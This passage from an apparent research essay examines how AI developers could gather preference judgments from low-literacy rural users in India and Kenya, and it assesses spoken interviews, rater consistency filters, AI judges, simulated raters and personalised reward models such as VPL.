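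| Sanmati (Karya) | 20,000 low-income women in eight Indian states | Identified gender bias in six languages | A test of gender bias, still in development |
| AIEP question set | Agronomists in Kenya and India | Wrote and rated answers to 114 farming questions | Tested finished models |
| Gikuyu speech data (AIEP) | More than 500 farmers | Recorded 275 hours of speech | Trained a speech recogniser |

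Many of *PARIKSHA*'s raters may have lived in villages, since Karya focuses on rural and marginalised communities. But Watts and colleagues recorded nothing about them except their native language. Microsoft says on its *PARIKSHA* web page that the workers "represent the average Indian", but nobody can check this without knowing their schooling or where they live.

The raters also had to be able to read, because the task showed them a question and two answers of up to 300 words on a smartphone. They chose one answer or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. They slightly favoured the longer answer, and this preference grew with the difference in length, up to a difference of about 100 words. In the cases the researchers read through, raters liked everyday language, clear formatting and explanations with examples. The longer answers may have come from better models, but this result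 also doesn't support the idea that villagers want short answers.

The Samiksha pilot recorded the schooling of its 15 question writers. One had stopped at high school, ten were at undergraduate level and four at graduate level. All had already done data work for Karya. They may have known a lot about village life, but few, if any, would have found a paragraph hard to read. Karya can reach a wider group for other tasks. Its *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* reports that Karya hired more than 5,000 villagers in 80 districts for one speech project, but they recorded sentences and did not judge answers.

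Hamna and colleagues also interviewed five Indian non-profits. One had found that village health workers prefer concise answers, while patients and carers prefer longer, more reassuring ones. The pilot couldn't test this because the researchers set the same word limit for every model to stop length from influencing the raters. Several staff members warned that they could not speak for users.

Agronomists chose some of the questions in the AIEP set, and the rest were common among the 28,896 questions users had asked. The agronomists wrote model answers, then rated several chat models' answers for accuracy, completeness, relevance, practicality and ease of understanding. They gave every model high marks, with no significant differences between them. Yet a third of the farmers in AIEP's survey did not find the advice easy to understand, so experts' ratings may be a poor guide to how clear farmers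 find it.

Digital Green has built a larger set, with 5,000 questions and answers for Bihar as of April 2025. The set draws on 2.2 million queries from farmers in several countries, and expert reviewers checked every answer. This partly solves the lack of questions from farmers, but not the lack of farmers as raters. Digital Green Trust says FarmerChat has reached over 900,000 farmers in India, 45% of them women. If the app occasionally offered two answers and asked which was more useful, it could collect more choices from farmers in a week than any of these projects has collected so far.

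AI companies have so far mostly asked experts for these judgments. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of farming and legal advice, with specialists from Digital Green and the legal non-profit Adalat AI. Anthropic says the results will inform how it improves future models, which could range from creating a new training set to listing known faults. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test of Indian languages and culture for which experts wrote the ideal answers.

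### Asking someone who does not read easily

A person who can't comfortably read two answers can still choose between them. A session with the goat's owner might go like this:

1. She asks a question of her own aloud, and the interviewer repeats it to check that they have understood.
2. She hears two answers, in random order and in the same voice.
3. She picks the first or the second, or says that they are equally good or that neither is any use.
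4. She explains her choice aloud and describes what she would do if she followed that answer.
5. Later, she hears a few of the pairs again in the opposite order.

A farmer can judge answers to her own question better than answers to a made-up one, which leaves out details she would need. Collis and colleagues found that the right farming advice often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already used and what she can afford. Asking people to make up questions also shapes what they ask. When Hamna and colleagues showed their question writers an example about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites.

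Listening to two answers takes longer than reading them and strains memory more. At 130 words a minute, the 350-word answer about the goat lasts almost three minutes, and the owner may have forgotten the beginning by the end. Two 50-word answers take under a minute together. But if every pair is short, the data can't show whether she would have wanted more, the same problem PRISM's length limit caused. One way around this is to play a short answer, then let her choose between hearing more detail and asking her next question. Both options take up her time, so her choice gives some evidence of how much she values detail.

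Pictures can help with some comparisons. Digital Green found that its rural users took more readily to images and videos than to typing or recording a question. Photographs of a level bottle cap and a kitchen scale, side by side, would make the difference between two doses obvious. But they would also change what the rater is judging, and a rater who prefers an illustrated answer may not prefer the same answer without the picture.

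Collecting the spoken explanation is already common practice, and both Pariksha and the Samiksha pilot did it. The explanation helps developers tell a preference from a misunderstanding. If the owner picks an answer because "it says to wait until Sunday" when it actually says to fetch a vet at once, the wording failed, and the developer should not count her choice as a vote for waiting. Most of the Pariksha workers who gave feedback also found it easier to choose between two answers than to rate one on several qualities, and rating sometimes required them to check facts online.

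Interviewers are expensive, so developers will want to automate these sessions. The best evidence on whether they can comes from *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026), which describes a voice system that fills in a form over the phone. A non-profit is piloting the system in rural Maharashtra to enrol low-income mothers in a health programme. One model transcribes the caller's speech, and a language model extracts the answer. Fixed rules then check the answer (a phone number must have ten digits, for example), repeat the question if the answer fails, and choose the next question.

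The researchers tested it on 960 simulated calls about a 12-field form. With perfect transcripts, the better language models filled in more than 99% of the fields correctly. With transcripts from real speech recognisers, accuracy fell by up to 41 points, with the largest drop when GLM-5.1 was paired with one particular recogniser. GPT-5.5 and two Claude models lost between 7 and 15 points, depending on the recogniser.

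The voices belonged to five Hindi-speaking women who recorded scripted answers, some in noisy places or far from the microphone. Real callers hesitate and correct themselves, so they would probably be harder to understand. But recognizing "first" or "second" is much easier than capturing names, dates and phone numbers, as FormBharo has to. Callers could also press a key. Dalmia and colleagues cite one study in which users preferred keys to poor speech recognition, and another in which both low-literate and literate people completed more tasks with a well-designed speech system.

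### Answers that bend to the interview

Collecting judgments aloud instead of in writing introduces other distortions, because people tend to agree with an interviewer, pick the option they heard last, and defer to anyone who seems to have authority.

The tendency to pick the last option is the easiest to handle. Suppose that 80% of farmers prefer the bottle-cap answer, but 30% of them name the answer they heard last, regardless of preference. If the interviewer always plays the bottle-cap answer second, 86% will choose it, and if she always plays it first, 56% will. Random order gives 71%, which still understates the preference because the choices based on position pull the result towards 50%. If she plays some pairs twice, once in each order, a developer can see how many people choose by position and correct for it.

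In Pariksha, Watts and colleagues ran such a check by repeating 10% of the pairs with the two answers swapped. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. That is a good sign for smartphone raters, but they could look back at both answers, which someone listening over a phone call can't do. If a verdict means the majority of three raters, as elsewhere in the study, individual raters may have been less consistent than that figure suggests.

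People's tendency to agree with the interviewer distorts results most when the question is "Was this answer helpful?" When the health workers' chatbot in Rajasthan asked this, 96% of replies were yes. A choice between two answers gives a polite person nothing to agree with, as long as the interviewer doesn't know which answer the developer hopes will win. An automated caller can still hint at a preferred answer. In Maurya's study, the phone system that got the most replies made sounds such as "hmm", which would steer people's choices if they were warmer after one answer than the other.

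Deference to authority is harder to remove. Some of those health workers trusted the chatbot because the health ministry backed it. An interviewer can hide where the answers come from, but one answer may still sound more official. "Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare" sounds like a government leaflet, and a farmer may choose it out of respect and then never use it. The interviewer would detect this better by asking her how she would measure out the dose than by asking again which answer she prefers.

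### Are the answers preferences at all?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the behavioural research behind these worries to criticise RLHF more broadly. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. On other questions they form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, and might form a different one the next day. Some ratings are mistakes. Only the remaining ratings reflect stable preferences, which a reward model could usefully learn.

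To show how common the problem is, the researchers looked in PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People are unlikely to have strong views about a greeting, and the researchers accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

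In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. If that carried over to chat models, a developer's choice of quality filter could determine what the model refuses to discuss.

The 18.6% may be too high. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers kept only the consistent raters, and 11 changed when they kept only the inconsistent ones. The total of 28 would be 18.7% of 150 prompts. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, removing inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

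The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. For this result, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings, rather than asking people the same thing twice. Someone who thinks some questions about drugs are harmless and others are dangerous would therefore count as inconsistent, though they may be making careful distinctions. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by these measures produces a better reward model.

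### Would a consistency filter remove low-literacy raters first?

Ghafouri and colleagues found no link between schooling and inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms raters. That is mildly reassuring about people who left school early but read well. The finding may not apply to people who read badly, because their inconsistency would come from difficulty reading rather than lack of schooling.

Suppose a low-literacy rater has firm preferences but gets lost in the text and guesses about 30% of the time. Half of her guesses will be right by luck, so 85% of her choices still match what she wants. If she sees a pair twice, her two choices agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A fluent reader who guesses 5% of the time agrees with himself 95% of the time. If a developer repeats 20 pairs and drops anyone who chooses differently the second time on more than four, nearly all the fluent readers would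 pass, but only about 39% of the low-literacy raters would.

The filter would thus remove most of a group whose choices are right 85% of the time. Keeping them costs something, since it takes about twice as many of their judgments to measure a preference as precisely as with someone who never guesses. But that only requires more judgments, while removing them leaves a gap that no later step can fill. (The guessing rates and the cutoff are invented, but any cutoff strict enough to catch careless raters will also catch people who struggle with the text.)

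Reading the answers aloud is a better first response because it treats the cause. If the owner's choices become stable when she hears the answers, the problem was reading them on a screen. If her choices stay unstable, she may not care which answer she gets, and the developer can reasonably give those pairs less weight.

Small samples per person are another reason not to filter out individual raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated pairs per rater, making up 5 to 8% of the work. That suits a professional who judges hundreds of pairs, but a farmer who judges 20 pairs in an interview might see only one or two of them again, too few to tell whether she is reliable. With 200 farmers, the repeats would show how reliable the group is and which pairs confuse people.

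Consistency checks also can't detect errors that arise when raters interpret "better" differently. One rater may take it to mean more informative while another takes it to mean easier to act on, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. A developer has to listen to their explanations to notice the difference.

### Choosing whom and what to ask next

A fixed budget buys more information if a developer chooses the next rater carefully. A standard rule from survey sampling gives the most accurate population average for the money:

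judgments from group g ∝ P × s / √c

Here P is the group's share of the population, s is how much choices vary within the group, and c is the cost of one judgment. Suppose the missing group makes up 40% of the population, its choices vary as much as everyone else's, and an assisted judgment costs four times as much as a written one. The ratio of the missing group's judgments to everyone else's should then be 0.4/2 to 0.6/1, or 1 to 3.

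In a dataset like PRISM, which has 1,457 participants who finished secondary school and 43 who did not, that would mean raising the second number to about 486. Until then, every additional rater should come from the missing group, even though those raters cost more. A developer who wants to serve that group well, and not just improve the average, should recruit more than 486.

The rule works only if the developer knows who belongs to the group. None of the projects in the table is known to have tested its raters' reading. Asking each new rater to read one sentence aloud would take seconds and measure reading ability better than years of schooling does. Recruiting through existing workers is cheap. One student in Kerala told Karya that her friends and then her mother had signed up after her. But workers tend to bring in people like themselves, so a developer also needs quotas for older people,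 those who can't read and those without a smartphone.

Choosing which pairs to ask about is harder. A common approach, called active learning, picks the pairs on which the current model is least certain. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one answer wins. This product is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair where the model predicts 95%, so the method would choose pairs with p near 0.5.

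Choosing which pairs to ask about based on the current model's uncertainty can fail badly for a group that is missing from the data. Because the model learned from other people, it may assign a 95% probability that everyone prefers kilograms to bottle caps. The method would then never select that comparison for the farmers who disagree. People are also most likely to make up a preference on the spot when the choice is close, so the pairs that look most informative may produce the least stable answers.

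A safer plan is to spend part of the budget on random pairs and part on pairs where someone who knows the group expects it to differ. The random pairs also give an agreement rate that isn't skewed by deliberately choosing difficult pairs. Chat logs can also give a skewed sample of questions. AIEP took common questions from its users, but a farmer who gave up after one bad answer hardly appears in the logs.

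### Pay and consent

Judgments in India are cheap by the standards of AI companies. Watts and colleagues paid Rs 10 (about 12 US cents at the time) per judgment, or about $11,000 for all 90,000. Each took about five minutes, so a worker earned around Rs 120 ($1.45) an hour. The Samiksha pilot paid Rs 20 per response evaluated. Watts and colleagues describe Karya's pay as several times India's minimum wage, and Bali, in *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, puts it at 20 times. Meta's vendor paid raters at least $28 an hour for Community Alignment, which also included India.

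Paying by the task penalises the people targeted elicitation is meant to reach. Someone who needs 15 minutes to read a pair would earn Rs 40 an hour while a fluent reader earns Rs 120, and the slower reader could earn more by guessing. Paying for time removes that incentive. The work is also irregular. By the end of 2025, Karya had paid out $3.2 million, an average of about $24 for each worker who had joined, although many had joined only that year.

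If someone can't read a consent form, the interviewer has to explain the project and its risks aloud and record the reply. A voice recording can identify the speaker, and a question about her life may reveal more than she intended. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, gives the example of a woman who asks how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. If she shares a phone with him, even playing the answer aloud could put her in danger.

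Hamna and colleagues told their question writers to leave out personal information. They used real chat logs only if the non-profits had obtained users' consent and the logs contained no identifying details. Karya's code of conduct covers fair pay, informed consent and complaints.

Consent to test a model should not count as consent to train one. A company can delete a tester's choices from a table of results, but it can't easily remove them from a reward model trained on them, and it may earn money from that model for years. People also need to know that they can refuse without losing anything, which is hard to believe when the request comes from the organisation that enrols them in a health programme.

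### Has it improved a model?

The closest thing to a before-and-after result concerns speech recognition, not preferences. Digital Green, Karya and the software company Gooey.ai used 76 validated hours of farmers' recordings to train a speech recogniser for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. Collis and colleagues report that it was the best available at the time, so recording the missing people improved a tool they need. But the results were much worse when the researchers combined speech recognition with machine translation, partly because Gikuyu has no standard spelling and the translation models reacted to small differences in accents. As a result, a farmer asking a question would still often have got a poor answer.

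Feedback from farmers has also changed how some chatbots talk. IFPRI's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (2026) describes an Indian voice service whose farmers said that even correct answers sounded unnatural. In response, the developers recorded real conversations between scientists and farmers and fine-tuned their models on them. This training data showed how experts talk to farmers but did not record which answers farmers prefer.

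An affordable direct test would compare two reward models that differ only in whether low-literacy raters contributed to the training data. Both models would train on the same number of judgments, so that the amount of data couldn't explain any difference. They would then predict the choices of low-literacy people who had supplied no training data. By the earlier estimate, 18 judgments from each of about 440 people would be enough to measure the agreement rate to within 1.5 points. These test judgments would cost about $950 at Pariksha's rates, and less than $10,000 even if assisted interviews cost ten times as much.

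A better agreement rate wouldn't be enough to show that the gap is fixed, because a reward model's preferences don't always carry over to the chat model. The developer would also have to tune a chat model on each reward model and show the answers to the same kind of people. They could say which answer they prefer and then measure out the fertiliser as it instructs, which would show whether they could use the answer they preferred.

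## Can AI judges, simulated raters or personalised models stand in for them?

Hundreds of assisted interviews are slow and expensive, so developers may instead have an AI judge compare answers by a written rule, ask a language model to choose as a villager would, or train a reward model that infers each user's preferences from a few choices. None of these methods can supply uncollected facts about the missing users. Once someone has collected those facts, though, a written rule lets an AI judge apply them to many comparisons at little cost.

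### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge is a language model that compares answers in a rater's place. The developer writes a principle, such as "use plain words the user can follow", and puts it in a prompt with the user's question and two answers. The prompt asks which answer fits the principle better, A or B, and the probability that the judge gives each letter becomes the label. If q is the probability for A, the pair adds this penalty to the reward model's training:

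−q × ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) × ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

With q = 0.8, the penalty is lowest when A scores 1.39 higher than B, as it would be if 80 out of 100 raters had picked A. Anthropic introduced a version of this method in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. The judge's labels replaced people's choices about which answer was less harmful, while people still chose which was more helpful.

An AI judge's labels reflect the views of whoever wrote the principle it applies and of the people whose text and choices shaped it. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out that language models learn from people who write in public, and only from what they choose to say. Someone who can't write comfortably contributes almost nothing to that public writing.

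A principle about plain words also does not correct the judge's other biases. In *PRISM-X*, the follow-up study to PRISM, GPT-4o ranked conversations on behalf of the participants. It favoured length about as strongly as they did, with each extra 100 characters raising the odds of first place by about 15%. It also favoured whichever conversation came first in its prompt. Showing each pair in both orders, as with human raters, reduces the order bias but not the preference for length.

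An AI judge can recognise short sentences and common words, but it has to guess which words a particular user can follow. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that language models struggle to "unknow" what they know. A judge familiar with split doses may therefore accept "apply a split dose of urea" as plain language.

More specific principles leave the judge less to guess. For example, a developer could write "give fertiliser doses in a household measure as well as in kilograms". A few dozen interviews might be enough to learn that farmers measure with bottle caps, and the judge could then apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of pairs. In Constitutional AI, the model also rewrites its own answers to fit a principle. A developer could use this step to produce the bottle-cap answers that no model wrote by default, which reweighting can't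 do.

This works well for units because one answer can give both, with little loss to anyone. Length is harder because people want different amounts of detail. If a developer assumed that villagers like short answers and wrote "be brief" into the principles, the judge would apply that mistake to every pair. The farmers in Kenya and Bihar who complained about missing information would be worse off. Before relying on a principle, a developer should check the judge's labels against choices by some of the people it is meant to help.

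### Simulated raters who read too well

A simulated rater is given a description of a person instead of a principle. The prompt might be "You are a goat farmer who left school at eleven", followed by two answers to choose between. No published test appears to have compared such choices with those of real rural or low-literacy people. The closest tests are of reading skills, and the simulated people in them were too capable.

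In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could imitate people who read charts badly. The model answered a 53-question chart-reading test as someone with low, medium or high skill. The low-skill description said, for example, that the person struggles with most charts and doesn't know the word "correlation". In an earlier study, 191 crowdworkers averaged about 65%, and Panda counted anyone with 27 or fewer correct answers, about half, as low-skill.

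| Description given to the model | Correct answers from chart images | Correct answers from text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 75% | 98% |
| Medium skill | 73% | 97% |
| High skill | 75% | 97% |
| None | 69% | 97% |

Telling Claude that it read charts badly did not lower its score. The questions on which the high-skill version beat the low-skill one were also unrelated to those that separate skilled people from unskilled ones (the correlation was −0.08 with images). In a second test, all three versions rated every chart as more attractive than real people had.

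Chart reading is only a proxy for literacy, and Panda tested one model. Panda's explanation is that few texts come from people who can't read a chart, because describing the difficulty takes some of the skill they lack. Still, the same reasoning applies to reading in general. Even when a model does simulate mistakes, they may be too orderly to resemble real confusion.

Tests of simulated schoolchildren gave similar results. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that models given this instruction greatly overestimated how well real pupils do on a reading test. Explicitly limiting what the simulated pupil could know reduced the overestimate. According to interviews with teachers cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), simulated students also used uniformly complex language.

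One possible fix is to have another model estimate how likely a person of a given background is to know each fact, and to let the simulated person use the fact only with that probability. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes this as work in progress. For the goat's owner, the obvious way to get these estimates would be to test people like her.

### Too little disagreement

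Simulated people also agree with each other too much. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models expressed the same viewpoint on half the survey questions tested, whatever the person's demographic profile. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) checked how well simulated samples covered the range of real respondents on two surveys. Under the study's main settings, every language model did worse than a simple program that drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question.

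When simulated groups do differ, the differences may come from stereotypes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which models flattened or caricatured groups. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared two models' answers with real survey answers from 30 European countries. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries gave better estimates of a country's attitudes than the models did.

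Exaggerated agreement can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose the usual raters supply 60% of the choices and pick a long answer 70% of the time. Villagers should supply the other 40%, and they are divided, with 40% picking the long answer. Together, people prefer it 58% of the time. Now replace the villagers with simulated ones who nearly all want short answers, so that only 5% pick the long one. The total falls to 44%, and the tuned model switches to an answer that most people like less. (These percentages are invented.)

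Simulated raters may still help a developer decide what to ask real people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) collected simulated answers before running the real survey. When 22 questions were ranked by average answer, the simulated ranking matched the real one fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). For three of the four traits tested, the simulations also predicted which questions would divide groups and in which direction. They were less reliable about everyday life, predicting that people walked a few times a week when the real average was a few times a month. A developer could use simulations to pick response pairs on which villagers and city residents might disagree, then show those pairs to both groups.

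Simulations also improve when they use real people's answers. In the same study, training the model on an earlier round of the survey helped it predict which questions people would disagree on most, though it still underestimated how much they disagreed. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* found that simulations built on a person's other survey answers varied more than those built only on demographics, but nobody has such answers for people who never took part.

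### The 10th Village

*Who Benefits from Alignment?* (Berber and Oğuztüzün, 2026) uses simulated raters in place of people throughout its experiment. Its synthetic dataset, the 10th Village, contains 5,000 imaginary Americans with personality traits and with ages, schooling and incomes in proportions based on census data. Berber and Oğuztüzün call them villagers, but their locations came from a database of US cities, and the analysis has no measure of rural residence.

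The experiment had four steps:

1. Llama 3 8B played each villager and reacted to ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or having no friends.
2. For each problem, it wrote one option that the villager would choose and one that they would reject, which gave 50,000 pairs.
3. The researchers used DPO to tune the same model on all the pairs.
4. Another copy of Llama 3 8B scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the answers before and after tuning matched what each villager had chosen.

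More educated villagers gained more from tuning, but the effect was tiny, at a statistically significant 0.0008 for each step up the education scale. If the nine levels are numbered in order, a villager with a doctorate gained about 0.006 more than one who had left school by eighth grade. That gap was about 0.015 for social problems and almost zero for money problems. The kind of problem mattered far more than education, with gains 0.075 lower for social problems than for money problems. The coefficients imply that tuning made answers to social problems match slightly less well.

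Berber and Oğuztüzün shuffled the education labels 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced as large an effect on social problems. The pattern also remained when the judge was given no profile or a random one, so bias in the judge about educated people probably doesn't explain it. But Llama had generated the villagers' preferences from prompts that included their schooling, so the checks show that simulated graduates differ from simulated early school leavers, but not that real ones do.

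About 450 of the villagers simulated with Llama had not finished high school, compared with the 43 early school leavers in PRISM. A sample of 450 real people would be a large improvement, but simulating another 10,000 villagers would only measure more precisely how Llama portrays early school leavers.

### People and their simulations on the same task

*PRISM-X* offers a better test because real people and their simulations did the same task. In September 2025, 530 of the original PRISM participants talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and ranked them on each of four topics. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics and what they had written in 2023 about their values and their ideal AI. It ranked the participant's real conversations in one version, and in the other it held its own conversations with the same models before ranking them.

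The table compares these rankings with the participants' own. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the first column shows how well participants' scores for the models matched their own rankings.

| | Participants | GPT-4o, real conversations | GPT-4o, its own conversations | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite as the participant's ranking | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% | 25% |
| Agreement on the whole order (1 is perfect) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
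| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% | 25% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulations ranked the four models much as people had, and the simulated and human estimates of the models' overall strengths had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But four models are easy to rank, and GPT-4o still swapped the top two when given the real conversations. A developer might be able to use simulations like these to find out which model is more popular, but could not predict from them what a particular farmer would choose.

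The simulated participants also wrote differently from real people. An AI grader scored their messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness, against 7.3 for the real ones. The real messages were shorter and less formal, and had more mistakes. The topics differed too: simulated participants talked about universal basic income and remote work, while real people brought up abortion and immigration. A simulated farmer who writes polished paragraphs can't show how a chat model handles a short question spelled phonetically.

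Only five of the 530 participants had not finished secondary school, and one described their English as basic. That is too few to tell whether GPT-4o imitated them better or worse than it did graduates. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and simulators trained on real behaviour may do better.

### How a personalised reward model infers a user's type

Developers can also train a personalised reward model, which can give the same answer different scores for different users, instead of replacing the missing rater. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that learns a user's type from a few choices, without information about their schooling or where they live. The paper's main example is a split between users who like detailed answers and users who like concise ones.

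The method, known as VPL, has two parts. An encoder reads a handful of choices by one person and turns them into a range of likely values for a list of numbers, z, which describes that person's tastes. The reward model then scores each answer using z as well as the text:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

The two parts train together to minimise the usual penalty for wrong predictions, plus a second penalty that keeps the encoder's estimates of z close to a common starting distribution unless a person's choices give reason to move away from it. The data only need to record which judgments came from the same person.

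A simplified version with two types shows how quickly this can work. Suppose 90% of the people in the training data like detail and pick the long answer 80% of the time, while 10% like brevity and pick it 20% of the time. A new user picks the short answer every time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that she likes brevity:

| Short answers picked | Chance that she likes brevity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
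| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 88% |

VPL could help with the college-advice chatbot imagined by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learned to mention the Pell Grant less. A poorer student who picked the answer about aid two or three times would get a reward model that favours such answers, but only if enough poorer students had made similar choices in the training data.

VPL was tested on two artificial users, one that favoured helpfulness and one that favoured honesty. It predicted their choices with 75% accuracy using GPT-2 and 76% using Llama 2 7B, while a standard reward model scored 50% and 47%. The comparison favours VPL because the researchers kept only pairs on which the two users disagreed, and a model that can't distinguish between the users can't score above 50% on those pairs. With four artificial users, VPL's accuracy was 61%, against 53% for the standard model.

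VPL still beat the other methods when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of a user's sample choices, more than the 15% that the low-literacy rater in the earlier example got wrong. Sparse training data are a bigger problem than such mistakes. Kim and Kim found in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when data are sparse, VPL's rewards can stop depending on z, which turns it back into a single reward model. Their fix adds imaginary raters whose choices are the opposite of the real raters'. That could help the model represent someone who dislikes long answers, but reversing a choice between two answers in kilograms doesn't show whether a user would prefer bottle caps.

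### A user whose type is missing from the data

Bayes' rule only compares user types already in the model. Suppose the goat's owner likes detail but needs amounts measured in bottle caps, and nobody in the training data judged an answer that used them. After she picks the long answer three times, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to her being an ordinary user who likes detail. It then gives higher scores to long answers in kilograms. More questions about length would raise that probability further without revealing that she needs bottle caps.

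The artificial users in VPL's language tests all belonged to types that were in the training data. Poddar and colleagues describe their test with reversed choices as evidence about new users whose preferences resemble those seen in training. The model might still work well for a user with a new combination of familiar tastes, since z can take values between the known types, but it has nothing to combine for a taste that no training choice revealed.

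*PRISM-X* tested a different personalisation method on real people. It used PRISM to tune Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. One version learned from all the participants' choices together. The other also learned a short code for each participant, which it added to the start of every conversation with that person. The codes are mixtures of shared components learned from all the participants, so they too depend on who was in the data.

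When the participants returned two years later, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points out of 100 higher than the original Llama, and the personalised version 5.8 points higher. Three-quarters of the personalised version's improvement therefore came from learning what PRISM's participants had in common, which is encouraging for newcomers who resemble them. But both versions also learned to write longer answers, because each extra 100 characters in a first answer went with 57% higher odds of being chosen. A newcomer who reads slowly would also get longer answers and, unlike the participants, would have no personal code to correct for this.

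### A user who gives no feedback

People who give a personalised model no feedback get the raters' average taste, which is the problem personalisation was supposed to solve. The tuned model in *PRISM-X* gives users it has no data on a generic code trained on every participant's choices. VPL performs like a standard reward model when a user's choices carry no information. In the example above, a user who has made no choices has a 90% chance of being treated as someone who likes detail, because most of the raters did.

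The people least likely to give feedback may be those who most need a different answer. Listening to eight pairs of 300-word answers, 4,800 words in all, takes about 37 minutes at 130 words a minute. Poddar and colleagues found that choosing the most informative pairs roughly halved the number needed, but they tested this on simulated robot tasks.

Guessing a user's preferences from a description of them is quicker but less reliable. In *PRISM-X*, Llama models that received a participant's demographics or a summary of their preferences did worse than the original model without them, largely because their answers were shorter. Larger models would probably use such descriptions better. Participants also gave methods that ask for preferences directly a higher average acceptability score (74 out of 100) than methods that infer them from things like chat history or demographics (53).

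A chat model can also ask for details that users leave out, as Park, Donahue and Raghavan point out in *When to Ask a Question*. Otherwise, they write, models fill in those details from general knowledge about people, which can favour the majority. "Do you have a scale?" takes a few seconds to say aloud and settles which unit the farmer can use. The model first has to learn that some farmers don't have a scale, and a developer who has talked to a few such farmers could put that into a written principle.
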